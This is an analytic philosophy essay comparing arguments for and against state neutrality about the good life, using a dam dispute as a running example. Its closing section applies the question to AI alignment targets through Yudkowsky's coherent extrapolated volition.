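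Dworkin thought that American conservatives accept the first premise too. But in the conservative theory he described, treating someone as an equal means treating him as a good or wise person would wish to be treated, which requires a view about what is good. So even on Dworkin's own account, equal respect doesn't settle whether neutrality is required. The third premise is a liberal interpretation of the first, and he needs to show it is the right one.

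Raz rejected that interpretation. He wanted the state to encourage what is valuable and discourage what is worthless. Tahzib (2019) quotes his statement of this view in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* as typical of perfectionists. A perfectionist can say that ranking aims is different from ranking people. Anna thinks the dam is a terrible idea, but nobody infers that she thinks Ben matters less than her. People also change their aims, sometimes because a friend has convinced them that they were wrong, without gaining or losing moral standing.

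A defender of Dworkin could answer that officials, unlike Anna, control resources that belong to everyone. If they spend more on river lovers because they think river lovers have better lives, Ben gets less because of their opinion of his life. This is a real complaint, but it doesn't show that the officials care less about him. A doctor who refuses to prescribe what a patient asks for may care about him as much as about her other patients.

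The best case for perfectionism appeals to concern for welfare. Arneson, in *Description of Research*, says he has always resisted the idea that a society could be just whether or not its members lead genuinely good lives. If he is right, an arbiter who cares about Ben should care whether Ben's pursuits are good, and offer him something better if she can. A town might have enough money for either a library or a hall of slot machines. If the council refused on principle to consider which would be better for people's lives, it isn't obvious that it would be showing the residents more concern.

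The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects that a perfectionist state resembles a village busybody who, in an example Tahzib discusses, gives out homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live properly, and generally meddles in things that are none of her business. Tahzib replies that this assumes what Kramer has to prove. Perfectionists like Raz, Wall and Tahzib himself think that states have a duty to help their citizens live well, in which case how citizens live is the state's business. Tahzib seems right, although the comparison does explain why many people would resent even a kindly perfectionist government.

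Dworkin's neutrality had limits. According to The New York Review of Books, he used "ethics" for convictions about which lives are good or bad for a person to lead, and "morality" for principles about how to treat other people. The claim that a gay man leads a bad life is ethical in this sense, so on this view the government shouldn't act on it, but it may prohibit burglary, which concerns how people treat one another. Bui argues in *Dworkinian Liberalism & Gay Rights* that a Dworkinian state can therefore be neutral about the ethical life without being neutral about moral values.

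With this distinction, the arbiter can say that Carla treats Anna badly, but not that Carla is wasting her life. Anna's claim that the river is valuable in itself fits neither category, because it isn't about how to live or how to treat other people. Dworkin's argument therefore leaves it unclear whether the arbiter has to be neutral on the point Anna and Ben disagree about.

Dworkin later moved further from Rawls. According to *Liberal equality political not erinaceous* (2013), Rawls avoided religious and ethical controversies to find principles that everyone could agree on. Dworkin argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* that a political morality is defective unless a rich account of ethics supports it. He would hardly have called such an account neutral.

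### Larmore's argument

Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, is less concerned with whether officials rank ways of life than with what they force people to do. He sees nothing wrong in judging people by standards they reject, but thinks that enforcing a standard is different. His argument has these steps:

1. Political principles are the moral principles that people back with force or the threat of force.
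2. Force isn't wrong in itself, because there could be no political life without it.
3. Persons can think and act on the basis of reasons.
4. Someone who secures obedience by threats alone appeals to this capacity only by giving people a penalty to fear, and so treats them merely as means.
5. To respect them also as ends, she must require that political principles be as justifiable to them as they are to her.
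6. Reasonable people persistently disagree about the good life.
7. So the basic principles of political life shouldn't depend on a contested conception of the good life.

Larmore uses "reasonable" to mean only that people think and talk in good faith and use their ordinary powers of reasoning as well as they can.

Speed limits illustrate the contrast in the fourth step. A driver who sees the point of a speed limit outside a school has a reason to slow down besides the fine, while one who thinks the limit is absurd has only the fine. But Larmore asks only whether there is a justification the second driver could accept, even if he doesn't actually accept it. Children's safety would presumably be one.

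According to *Justice and human good*, contemporary theorists of justice often assume that a legitimate state doesn't force people to follow principles they could reasonably reject, and take this to imply neutrality because people could reasonably reject any controversial conception of the good.

Larmore's argument avoids Raz's objection to Dworkin. Larmore can agree that the arbiter may respect Ben while thinking he is completely wrong about the dam. Larmore only denies that she may impose her opinion on Ben without a justification he could accept.

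Larmore's neutrality is also narrower than Dworkin's. Following Rawls, he applies the requirement mainly to basic constitutional principles, and he allows that voters may sometimes appeal to controversial ideals in other decisions. A permit for one dam is probably one of these other decisions. If the valley has a constitution that Ben has reason to accept, the arbiter may be able to rule for the river because she thinks wilderness is precious, without breaching Larmore's principle.

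The argument also barely applies to policies that don't threaten anyone. Sher lists four ways a state might promote the good: threats, incentives, non-rational manipulation and the provision of valuable options. If the arbiter offers free canoeing lessons so that people will come to love the river, nobody has to take them. The standard reply is that the state pays for the lessons with taxes, which it collects by force. But taxes also fund police and courts, so this reply shows at most that the lessons need a justification that taxpayers could accept.

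A perfectionist can also question the fifth step. Larmore notes that for Galston, we respect someone by fully explaining our reasons to him, whether or not he can appreciate them. Suppose the arbiter tells Ben exactly why she thinks the wild river matters more, listens to his objections for a week and answers every one. She has engaged his reason at least as seriously as an official who sends him a neutral ruling by post. Larmore accepts that there are many kinds of respect, but says liberals should regard his as the one relevant to politics. This gives a perfectionist little reason to prefer his idea of respect to Galston's, and the argument's conclusion depends on that choice.

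### Respect for choices that aren't the best

Sher discusses a broader group of arguments in *Autonomy and neutrality (2)*, a chapter of his 1997 book. They claim that we must treat each person as a rational agent who can shape his own destiny, and that a government fails to do so whenever it promotes a particular conception of the good. Schefczyk (2012), in *Neutralism, perfectionism and respect for persons*, defends an argument of this kind against him:

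1. Interference with a person's autonomous choice disrespects that person.
2. It is wrong to disrespect persons.
3. Officials disrespect persons if they interfere with individual autonomy in order to promote the parts of a conception of the good that people don't generally share.
4. So such interference is wrong.

Schefczyk thinks it is wrong even when it would certainly improve the person's life. He takes an example from Sher of a man who badly wants to marry but knows that the marriage will fail unless he gives up an unpromising career. The man would do best to marry, but he is about to choose the career, and he has decent reasons for it, meaning reasons without evident falsehoods or fallacies. Schefczyk believes that people have "first-person authority", a right to decide which of their own decent reasons to act on. So a friend may offer this man advice, but neither she nor the state may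 threaten or trick him into the better choice.

Sher asks why a government with well-grounded beliefs about the value of families, civility or high culture shouldn't sacrifice some autonomy to promote them. Schefczyk is tempted to answer that first-person authority is a fundamental right and needs no further justification. But he also sketches a justification, which is that autonomy is essential to being human and that people can't experience their lives as their own unless they make autonomous choices. He adds that an unchosen life, such as one with an arranged marriage, can still be rich in value. Even so, his justification sounds a lot like a view about what matters in life, and a religious order could reject it for the same reason it could reject Patten's appeal to self-determination.

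Officials who followed Schefczyk's principle would also have to decide whose reasons are decent. He thinks the state shouldn't run an emotional campaign against extramarital sex as long as some people have thoughtful reasons to defend it. He thinks a law against smoking wouldn't violate neutrality, because nobody seems to believe that smoking adds to the value of life, though the law might be wrong for other reasons. But many smokers would say that they enjoy smoking, and Schefczyk himself lists pleasure among the things that nearly everyone values.

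First-person authority is most plausible for marriages and careers, where a person mainly decides about her own life. It gives the arbiter less guidance about the river, since any decision about the river also changes the lives of people who wanted something else.

### Disagreements about justice

Reasonable people disagree about justice as well as about the good life. In *Knowing about the good*, another chapter of the same book, Sher argues that the difficulty of knowing the good can't justify neutrality. Simon Clarke, writing in the same symposium as Schefczyk, reports that Sher sees no more reason to be sceptical about the good than about the matters on which neutralists let governments act. Some liberals treat the two kinds of disagreement alike. Cato Unbound describes a liberalism based on terms that people can accept while they disagree about both the good life and the ideally just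 society, rather than on a shared truth about justice.

Suppose the law says that Ben owns the river because his grandfather bought it, and Anna believes that nobody can own a river. If she blocks the diggers, the police will remove her. She can object to this as reasonably as Ben could object to a ruling that wilderness is precious. If respect rules out using force on disputed grounds, the arbiter can't enforce the property law. But if the arbiter may enforce a disputed theory of justice, a perfectionist will ask why she may not also enforce a disputed theory of the good.

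Jonathan Quong answers this in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. In a justificatory disagreement, people share some basic premises but draw different conclusions from them. In a foundational disagreement, they don't share the premises. Quong calls citizens reasonable only if they already accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people, so their disagreements about justice are justificatory. Suppose one citizen wants to fund a flood barrier with a flat tax and another wants the rich to pay more. Each thinks the other's tax is unfair, but both can see that fairness is the right thing to argue about. The loser has to obey a law she thinks is mistaken, but she recognises the reason behind it.

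Disagreements about the good may be foundational. If the arbiter protects the river because it is sacred and Ben thinks nothing is sacred, he won't recognise her reason as a reason at all. Quong concludes that a state can justify its power to every reasonable citizen while enforcing contested views of justice, but not while enforcing contested views of the good.

The distinction explains something real about losing an argument, but it doesn't divide disputes quite where Quong needs it to. Some people who disagree about the good share their premises. Anna and Ben might agree that wild places and warm houses both make life better, and disagree only about how much each matters. The arbiter's reason would then be one the loser recognises. As Quong can reply, his definition of a reasonable citizen doesn't guarantee such agreement about the good, but where people happen to agree, his distinction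 gives the arbiter no reason to ignore that agreement.

Schefczyk similarly thinks that officials may promote values that nearly everyone shares, and may even act on their own philosophical reasons for a policy if people agree that the policy is reasonable. For example, one official may support compulsory schooling because knowledge is valuable in itself, and another because it leads to higher pleasures. Tahzib goes further. His "political perfectionism" allows the state to promote the good life but requires it to justify its actions to all reasonable citizens. If either is right, a state can satisfy something like Larmore's demand for justification without being neutral.

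Some disagreements about justice also seem to be foundational. According to a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, the first debate that *A Theory of Justice* inspired was about whether justice depends on utility or requires respect for individual rights on some other basis. A utilitarian may regard fairness as merely a useful habit. Quong could reply that people who don't accept fair cooperation between equals as a basic premise aren't reasonable in his sense, so the state needn't justify itself to them. This reply protects his claim that reasonable people's disagreements about justice are never foundational, but only because his definition of "reasonable" already includes agreement on that premise.

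Larmore can't use this reply, because his definition of "reasonable" doesn't include any commitment to fairness. He adds that commitment separately, by requiring that political principles be acceptable to people who are both reasonable and committed to equal respect.

### What equal respect takes for granted

Larmore's principle assumes that persons are the units of concern. Larmore (2014), in *What is political philosophy*, contrasts it with the view that the most important thing about a state is whether it pleases God, whether or not its members accept it. He distinguishes that view from the belief that God wants people to live under principles they can endorse as free and equal citizens, which he thinks was very important in the history of liberalism. So only some religious beliefs exclude equal respect. Some nationalists also deny that persons come first, because they think a nation's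 traditions matter more than its present members.

Utilitarians count everyone equally but put total welfare first, and Larmore mentions maximising the general welfare as another basis on which people could organise political life. Anna also rejects the assumption if she thinks the river has a claim of its own.

The principle also assumes that people have equal standing. Defenders of caste deny this when they say that birth fixes a person's rank and duties. Larmore observes that some individualists also deny it when they glorify the will to power of a few creative people and despise everybody else. So he doesn't treat respect for tradition as inherently opposed to liberalism, or individualism as inherently favorable to it.

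Finally, Larmore assumes that it matters whether people could accept the reasons for what the state makes them do. In Plato's *Republic*, philosophers rule because they know what is good, and the other citizens don't need to follow their reasoning. A benevolent despot could accept Larmore's other assumptions and reject only this one. He might care about each of his subjects and regard them all as equals, yet see no need for laws they could accept. Someone who thinks only results matter might agree with him, as long as he governs well.

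### Respect as a moral commitment

Larmore openly accepts that his foundation is a moral commitment, and he criticises Rawls and Jürgen Habermas for obscuring this in their own theories. Habermas holds that the only valid norms are those to which everyone affected could agree in rational discussion, and he denies that this principle is itself a moral one. Larmore asks why anybody should accept it, and answers that people who do already think they owe one another respect. Respect is therefore the reason citizens look for common ground, rather than part of the common ground they find. A review of his essay collection *The Autonomy of Morality* accordingly describes respect for all human beings as an "unconstructed" value in his theory.

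Larmore concludes from this that democracy depends on an individual right that no majority created, the right to be bound only by political principles whose justification one can rationally accept. He also concludes that every principle of legitimacy excludes somebody. The people a liberal state excludes aren't necessarily irrational, in his view, because someone can reason carefully and in good faith without accepting the principle of respect. Liberals have hoped that citizens would agree on the principle despite their other differences. Larmore thinks that education, peace and prosperity have done much to fulfil this hope, but he doesn't present it as a prediction.

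In *Respect for Persons* (2005), Larmore distinguishes universal accessibility from universal validity. People may have needed a particular religious and cultural history to appreciate that all human beings have equal dignity, but the idea may still apply to everyone. He doesn't think this history should make liberals less confident. We should give up a belief, he argues, when we have positive reasons to doubt it, and the fact that history might have taught us something else isn't such a reason. This seems correct, although someone brought up on Plato's view or in a theocracy could defend his own beliefs in the same way.

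The arbiter is in an awkward position towards people who aren't committed to equal respect. Suppose a theocrat asks her to close the river to bathers because God forbids mixed bathing, and threatens to block the path to it himself. She refuses, and the police keep the path open. Larmore would say that her principle is acceptable to anyone who is reasonable and committed to equal respect. The theocrat isn't committed to it, so she has justified the decision to the person he would be if he gave up part of his view. He could similarly say that his rule would be acceptable to her if she had faith.

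Larmore can answer, much as Nagel did in preferring Rawls's approach to Raz's, that his principle includes more people than its rivals would. But this doesn't make the arbiter neutral between the theocrat and the bathers. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel thinks liberalism depends on a "higher-order impartiality", which would have to help political opponents settle even their disagreements about what kind of equal respect people owe each other.

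## Neutrality as a starting point

Nagel opens that article with Robert Frost's joke that a liberal is someone who can't take his own side in an argument. He accepts that people will disagree about what impartiality requires, but he thinks this disagreement is at a different level from their disagreements about how to live. The theocrat can disagree at that level too, by saying that nobody should be impartial between God's law and its rivals, and the arbiter will have to give him a reason why she should be.

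### Perry's regress

In *Neutral Politics?*, the American legal scholar Michael Perry (1989) argued that no such reason could be neutral. Iwasa quotes the main passages, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who defends being neutral between two positions has to give a reason for it.
2. In real political disputes, at least one conception of the good implies that the community should be neutral, and at least one other implies that it should take a side.
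3. A case for neutrality has to affirm the first of these conceptions against the second.
4. So no case for neutrality is neutral among all conceptions of the good.

Perry cites an example from the theologian Franklin Gamwell. A state that decides not to prohibit abortion has implicitly decided against the religious convictions of people who want a prohibition, though it may think it has left the question to individuals. Perry also notes that Ackerman, a leading neutralist, had made the same point about justification.

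The arbiter might try to be neutral about neutrality as well. Suppose she proposes a fair coin and Ben objects that she should simply approve the dam. She could toss a second coin to choose between the first coin and Ben's proposal, which would cut the river's chances from a half to a quarter. If Ben objects again, a third coin cuts them to an eighth, and by the tenth coin they are below one in a thousand. Anna can restore the balance by objecting just as often that the arbiter should simply protect the river, but then the result depends on who is more stubborn. However many coins she tosses, the arbiter never accepts Ben's claim that she shouldn't leave the matter to chance.

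Perry's third step is too quick, because "neutral" could mean two things here. Suppose the arbiter tosses a coin because the last ruling caused a riot and she wants nobody to die over this one. Her reason may count as neutral in the sense that it doesn't depend on judging wilderness better than electricity, or one religion better than another. But a would-be martyr will reject it, because he thinks some things are worth dying for. Larmore thought that political neutrality could have a neutral justification, and the philosopher Seyla Benhabib disagreed. They could both be right if he meant a reason that doesn't rely on a controversial view of the good life and she meant a reason for everybody. Perry's argument rules out only the second kind of reason.

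Even that hope may be realistic in a small enough group. If everyone in the valley wants peace, nobody there can complain that the arbiter appealed to it. Perry objects that relying on shared beliefs still privileges those beliefs, and that people who seem to agree may share only a word. They might all say that resources should go to the worthy, while some mean worthy in God's eyes and others mean worthy by the laws of nature. The second objection is a good reason to check what people mean. The first seems less serious, since a bias against views that nobody in the valley holds doesn't wrong anyone there.

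Iwasa concludes from the regress that political discussion should be about which good to seek, not how to be neutral. But the case for any good also rests on reasons that somebody rejects. If Anna persuades the arbiter that wilderness is precious, the arbiter's decision won't have a neutral justification either. The regress shows only that neutrality is open to dispute like other policies, so it should be compared with them on its merits.

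### Rawls's original position

Some readers took Rawls's original position to be a starting point free of this bias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties receive a list of the major conceptions of justice and choose the one that best enables them to pursue their ends. Since they don't know their ends, they need another way to tell whether they would do well under a given conception. Rawls assumed they would want more rather than less of certain "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which he thought useful for almost any plan of life.

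Nagel's 1973 objection was partly to this assumption. He argued that primary goods aren't equally useful for every plan, because they help people who want to pursue their own path more than people whose good depends on how the members of a society are related to one another. Adina Schwartz similarly objected that a party who prefers more wealth to less would help choose a society that she would find unacceptable if she discovered she was a socialist.

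Will Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, distinguishes three versions of the charge that liberalism is biased towards individualistic ways of life, and argues that each misinterprets liberal theory. Rawls can reply that people need not spend their share of income on themselves. Monks, for example, can pool their incomes, and they need freedom of association to live by a common rule.

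This reply works better for groups that can live among people who don't share their aims than for people whose good requires everyone to take part. Suppose a hundred families hold a pasture in common, and the custom will end if even one of them fences off its share. If each family independently has a 99% chance of keeping to the custom, the chance that all of them will is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So a right to a separate share can end a custom that hardly anyone wants to end. Nagel was criticising the measure that the parties use, which requires them to count a separate share as a benefit before they know whether they belong to one of these families. A liberal may answer that this is only an unequal effect, and that liberals never promised equal effects, but that doesn't address his criticism of the measure.

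Kymlicka acknowledges that the critics raised important questions about the state, society and culture that liberals had ignored. Perry reports that by 1988 Rawls accepted that his theory was neutral in neither its procedure nor its effects. Rawls claimed only that its institutions were not intended to favour any of the conceptions of the good that the theory permits.

Waldron, another critic of Nagel's objection, replies more simply that neutrality was never supposed to come first. In *Legislation and Moral Neutrality* (1989), he describes it as the latest attempt to express something liberals have believed for centuries about how the state should treat its citizens' faith and convictions. Brian Feltham, in *Value Engaged*, quotes Waldron's remark that one doesn't have to be neutral "all the way down". Nagel seems to agree about the history, since he says in *Rawls and Liberalism* that the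 original impulse of the liberal tradition, in Locke and Kant, was the moral sovereignty of each individual. If so, Nagel found a real partiality in the original position, but one that liberals can admit to.

### Starting from doubt

Sceptics hope to defend neutrality without assuming any value. They argue that if nobody knows which conception of the good is right, the state should not favour one. Ian Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, explains why this is attractive. Defences of neutrality that appeal to autonomy or equality beg the question against people who reject those values, and a defence that relied only on facts would avoid this problem.

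Carroll illustrates the doubt with a dispute about clothes. One person thinks it is wrong to wear any colour except black, and another thinks it is wrong only to wear the colour of one's own skin. The sceptic keeps asking each of them for reasons until they reach beliefs for which they have no further reason. If those beliefs conflict, Carroll thinks there is no reason to prefer one to the other. He calls scepticism "strong" if it holds that there are no true normative claims, and "weak" if it holds only that we don't know whether there are any.

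Sher has two objections to deriving neutrality from either kind of scepticism. Doubt about all normative claims includes doubt about justice and rights, so the sceptic can't say that citizens have a right to neutral treatment. The argument also needs the premise that the state shouldn't act on claims whose truth nobody can know, which is itself a normative claim that the sceptic has to doubt.

The second objection applies to the river case. If the arbiter doubts every value, she has no reason to prefer the river to the dam, but she also has no reason to toss a coin instead of picking one of them, or to refuse to sell the permit to her cousin. To rule out the sale, she has to believe that corruption or favouritism is wrong. A more selective doubter could say that she should avoid destroying something whose value she doesn't yet understand. This is sensible, but it is a reason to leave the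 river alone, so it favours Anna.

Dworkin thought scepticism was the wrong reason for neutrality. In his view, people should be free to choose their own ideals because the choice matters enormously, and scepticism implies that it doesn't. He also thought we are surer that slavery is wrong than we could be of any sceptical argument to the contrary.

Galston denies that ignorance about the good leads to tolerance. He imagines a man who wants to impose his way of life on his neighbour. When she asks him to justify this, he says that he doesn't care about justification, or that his way of life requires others to live as he does. If she can appeal only to their shared ignorance, she has no further argument against him.

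Carroll tries to answer these objections by appealing to what people want. If someone wants to be on the other side of a door, we can advise him to open it without making any moral claim. Similarly, we can point out to the bully that he probably has other wants, that he might lose a fight, and that somebody stronger may later treat him the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that he values imposing his way of life at 10, a truce at 6, and losing a fight at 0. If his chance of winning is *q*, a fight is worth 10*q* to him, so he should prefer the truce unless *q* is above 60%.

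Carroll uses this kind of reasoning to argue that rational people bargaining over the terms of their society would, under fairly minimal conditions, agree to a neutral state. But they would agree to neutrality of effect, not the neutrality of justification that most liberals defend. He also admits that coalitions might keep forming and breaking up, in which case no agreement would be stable.

Carroll's reply to Galston is fair up to a point, since real bullies are seldom sure of winning. But if the bully's chance of winning rises to 70%, the same reasoning favours fighting, so it protects people only as long as they or their allies are dangerous. The reasoning also no longer depends on doubt. A believer who is certain of his faith but afraid of losing a war has the same reason to accept a truce, and the parties to the Peace of Augsburg did not need to be sceptics.

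### Neutrality for the sake of something else

Patten's neutrality is downstream of other values, meaning that people adopt it to serve something else they value. In one of his examples, the Americans stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. In another, constitution-makers protect speech whatever its content because they agree with Mill that free discussion reveals the truth and makes people happier. Their rule treats all opinions alike, even though their reason for it is controversial. Perry's argument doesn't apply to Patten's account because Patten doesn't claim a standpoint outside all values.

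This makes neutrality coherent, but the example works because Sweden has no part in the quarrel. Suppose instead that Sweden were winning a quarrel with Norway and asked the Americans to stay out. If the Americans agreed for the sake of their friendship with Sweden, Norway would be right to think they had taken Sweden's side. Similarly, self-determination can support neutrality between Anna and Ben, who aren't disputing it, but not between a theocrat and the liberals, who are.

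Patten keeps a more modest but still useful form of neutrality, a way to judge impartially between people who already share some values and disagree about the rest. The Danes also have good reason to ask why the Americans are staying out, since American neutrality may end when the friendship with Sweden does.

Feltham argues that we always need other values to determine when and how to be neutral. He compares neutrality with equality. Someone might value equality only because it is fair, and still find it clearer to ask which of two distributions is more equal than which is fairer. Feltham thinks neutrality never helps us in this way. If the arbiter should be neutral because it is fair, she can fully justify this by saying that it would be unfair to appeal to Ben's beliefs and not to Anna's. He also sees no standing reason to be more neutral about more things, though we may have a standing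 reason to want more freedom.

One of Feltham's examples comes from Dworkin, who thought that the state needn't help people with expensive tastes, but that it could protect the natural environment on neutral grounds because some ways of life would be impossible without it. In both cases, people may be unable to live as they want. Feltham asks why only the second loss counts, and says that we can't find out by thinking about neutrality. If Anna quoted Dworkin to the arbiter, Ben could ask the same question.

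Feltham seems right about how to choose a policy of neutrality. He accepts that such a policy can guide people correctly once they have chosen it, but he gives this fairly little weight. A judge who has committed to being neutral doesn't have to work out in each case what fairness requires. The parties can also check whether she gave them equal time to speak much more easily than they can check whether she was fair.

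If other values determine when to be neutral, neutrality is only a starting point. This could mean that there is a presumption in its favour, that it is a rule for a limited domain, or that it is a first procedure whose result may be partisan.

### A presumption

If neutrality is a presumption, anyone who wants to depart from it has to justify doing so. Patten's pro tanto reason is a demanding version of this idea. He would ask how much the departure harms people's fair opportunity for self-determination, how important the competing goal is, whether the state could achieve that goal while staying neutral, and what kind of commitment is at stake. A policy that denies people a fair opportunity to fulfil their religious commitments needs a compelling goal and has to be the least burdensome way of achieving it. Perfectionist goals can outweigh neutrality, so a state that accepted Patten's view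 could sometimes promote a way of life because it is good.

Patten's reason has weight, so it still counts after being outweighed, whereas a burden of proof has no further role once it is met. Suppose the arbiter has to toss a coin unless she is at least 80% confident that the dam is the better plan. If new evidence raises her confidence from 70% to 85%, Ben has met the burden and she approves the dam. Patten's reason would still favour the design that does least damage to what Anna cares about.

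A court or legislature usually has to decide whether the justification is good enough. The presumption won't protect Anna much if the person deciding is Ben's brother, although it may force him to publish his reasons. The presumption also requires people to know which option is neutral, and at the river both sides may claim that theirs is. Finally, the choice of presumption itself needs a defence. A religious order could ask why the burden falls on those who want to save souls and not on those who would leave them in danger.

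### A limited domain

A state can also be strictly neutral about some matters and openly partisan about others. Feltham develops this from the example of a country that stays neutral in one war while fighting in another. Similarly, a state could be neutral in how it distributes money but not in whose oaths it accepts in court, or neutral between religions but not between slaveholders and abolitionists.

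Patten uses "domain" for the conceptions of the good to which the state owes neutrality. In his later reply to critics, he says that neutrality applies once equal citizenship and democracy are in place. A state can protect these in different "formats" and, other things being equal, should prefer one that recognises and accommodates minorities. So a minority could appeal to neutrality to have its language used in parliament, but an opponent of parliaments couldn't appeal to neutrality to have them abolished.

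If the rule is strict, no other reason overrides it inside its domain. People then argue about the domain's boundary, and the rule doesn't determine where that should be. Locke excluded atheists because he thought promises and oaths did not bind them, and Catholics because he thought they denied toleration to others wherever they had power. Both groups could have disputed these claims, but they did not draw the boundary. In a modern state, the drafters of a constitution usually draw it and judges adjust it later.

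The political theorist Peter Balint also ties neutrality to a specified range, and considers it an ideal no state can fully reach. An unreachable ideal can still guide people if they can tell when they are getting closer. Raz remarked that neutrality comes in degrees, which seems to help, but according to Iwasa he also held that a state can't even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. The two claims are compatible if degrees depend on a baseline. If the agreed baseline is no arms sales, selling ten tanks to one army is further from neutrality than selling it two. People can't say which policy is closer to neutral until they agree on a baseline.

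The choice of range also affects which of two policies is more neutral. Suppose a town with ten religions is choosing between two calendars. The first gives two public holidays to each of the three largest religions and none to the others. The second gives two to the largest religion and one to each of the other nine. Among the three largest religions, the first calendar is more equal, because the second gives one of them an extra holiday. Among all ten, the second is more equal, because its largest gap is one holiday rather than two. The town therefore has to decide which religions to include before it can decide which calendar is more neutral.

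Within its domain, neutrality may also leave an official with too little basis for a decision. As Feltham points out, people who disagree about a policy disagree because of the values that a neutral official must ignore. The remaining values may still rule out some options, or even favour one. If the arbiter ignores Anna's and Ben's views about what makes the valley worth living in, she can still reject a dam that would burst. But she may have no way to choose between a safe dam and the wild river without a further rule.

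### A first procedure

Neutrality might also apply only to how people begin. They have an equal say in a first procedure, which can then produce whatever result they choose. The original position has this structure, since parties who don't know their own aims choose principles that will later prevent some of them from pursuing those aims. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed an initial procedure for deciding what an AI should pursue.)

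Suppose five towns each send one delegate to a constitutional convention, and the delegates vote three to two to establish a church. The convention was neutral between the towns in that each had one vote, but the constitution isn't neutral between their religions. Neutrality applied to the convention, which is over, so no competing reason has overridden it. The founders could have ruled out certain results in advance, such as an established church or the end of elections, but they would have needed a reason for each exclusion.

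The delegates decide what the constitution says, but whoever called the convention decided who could attend and how they would vote. If one town has more people than the other four together, giving each town one vote may lead to a different constitution than giving each person one vote. The two losing towns have some reason to accept the result if they agreed to the procedure before they knew they would lose. They have less reason if the new constitution also takes away their vote, because they cannot hope to win next time. A citizen who thinks that nobody should settle religious truth by voting had no reason to accept the procedure.

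Anna and Ben might agree to choose a judge for the river dispute together, each with a veto. If they both accept an engineer who has built six dams and openly likes them, he will probably approve a seventh. Anna can still say he is wrong about the river, but she will find it hard to deny that she helped choose him.

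## Whose values an AI system should serve

If Anna and Ben choose a bad judge, most of the damage stays in one valley, but the developers of a powerful AI system may be choosing a judge for a great many people at once. Their alignment target is what they intend the system to pursue, as distinct from the techniques they use to make it do so. Suppose a single system plans power grids, advises ministries and drafts laws for a billion people, who disagree about whether to dam rivers or leave them wild, and whether to establish a religious state or abolish religion. If the system slightly favours dams, it will do so everywhere, and nobody can appeal to an arbiter with different preferences.

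Developers have to decide whose aims an AI system should count, and what it should do when two people can't both succeed. Building a system that obeys its owner doesn't avoid these decisions, because the owner is a party to many of the disputes. Developers also can't rely on rules that everyone has already accepted, as a referee can.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to hand these decisions back to humanity. He proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should start by working out what people would want if they were better placed to judge. He called what a person would want under those conditions her "volition". Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is actually in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked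 but hasn't helped him.

The AI would model how each person's wishes would change if she knew more, thought faster, were more like the person she wishes she were, and had grown up further together with others. Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with Fred, who plans to kill Steve. Fred justifies the plan by saying that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and the plan would horrify him if his hatred faded, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because people change through contact with others, and he doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell.

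So besides Carla's vote, the AI would need a model of her mind detailed enough to predict whether she would still want Anna to lose if she knew all the facts, and whether she wishes she were less spiteful. If her grudge passed both tests, it would be part of her volition, because Yudkowsky's procedure has no separate filter for malice.

The AI would then act only where people's volitions cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring about a specific one. He had doubts about these rules before he finished the paper, because a rule that requires compromise is hard to remove by compromise. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop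 and call a programmer rather than guess.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives one example of agreement and one of disagreement. Nearly everyone would want to prevent an AI from turning them into paperclips, however much they learned, so the AI should prevent it. People might never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave their pizzas alone.

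Pizza is an easy case because everyone can have their own. If Anna and Ben would both oppose the dam once they knew that silt would fill the reservoir in ten years, the AI can act on their agreement. But if they would still disagree after learning everything, leaving the river alone gives Anna what she wanted. Arbital also suggests that when two people want different kinds of juice and a helper can bring only one, the helper should look for a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and then toss a coin or something similar to decide who wins. That may be the best anyone can do, but the arbiter could already do it without a superintelligence.

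Yudkowsky expected reflection to remove many disagreements, because some depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning and others on impulses that people would disown. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when two peoples each want the other to lose, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up. This is a reason for hope about feuds, but it helps less with Anna and Ben, who don't hate each other and might want incompatible things even if they were both saints.

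### Starting from everyone equally

Yudkowsky thinks the programmers of such an AI are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He considers Dennis, who says fairness requires Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky asks everyone else what policy he should follow towards people like Dennis, and deletes each person's name from that person's advice before reading it. None of them can then tell him to give the world to themselves, and they have no reason to tell him to give it to Dennis.

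In his other argument, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and cautious enough to build the AI, and who fear getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist in the same position. Telling him to follow the Quran would be useless because he wouldn't listen, and they don't want him to program his own morality. It would be better to tell him to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more, and to do the same for the rest of the world in case his own errors are too deep to correct this way. Yudkowsky then takes the advice himself. If each side follows the advice it would give the other, they have less reason to fight over who programs the AI.

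Arbital compares disagreement over an AI's values to two physicists disagreeing about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's number, and a number halfway between would satisfy neither, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. The comparison suits disagreements that evidence can settle, but Arbital accepts that two people may expect their volitions to differ even after extrapolation. It argues that neither could persuade third parties to favour his volition over the other's, so they should all settle on including everyone. Arbital calls this a "Schelling point", a solution that people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out.

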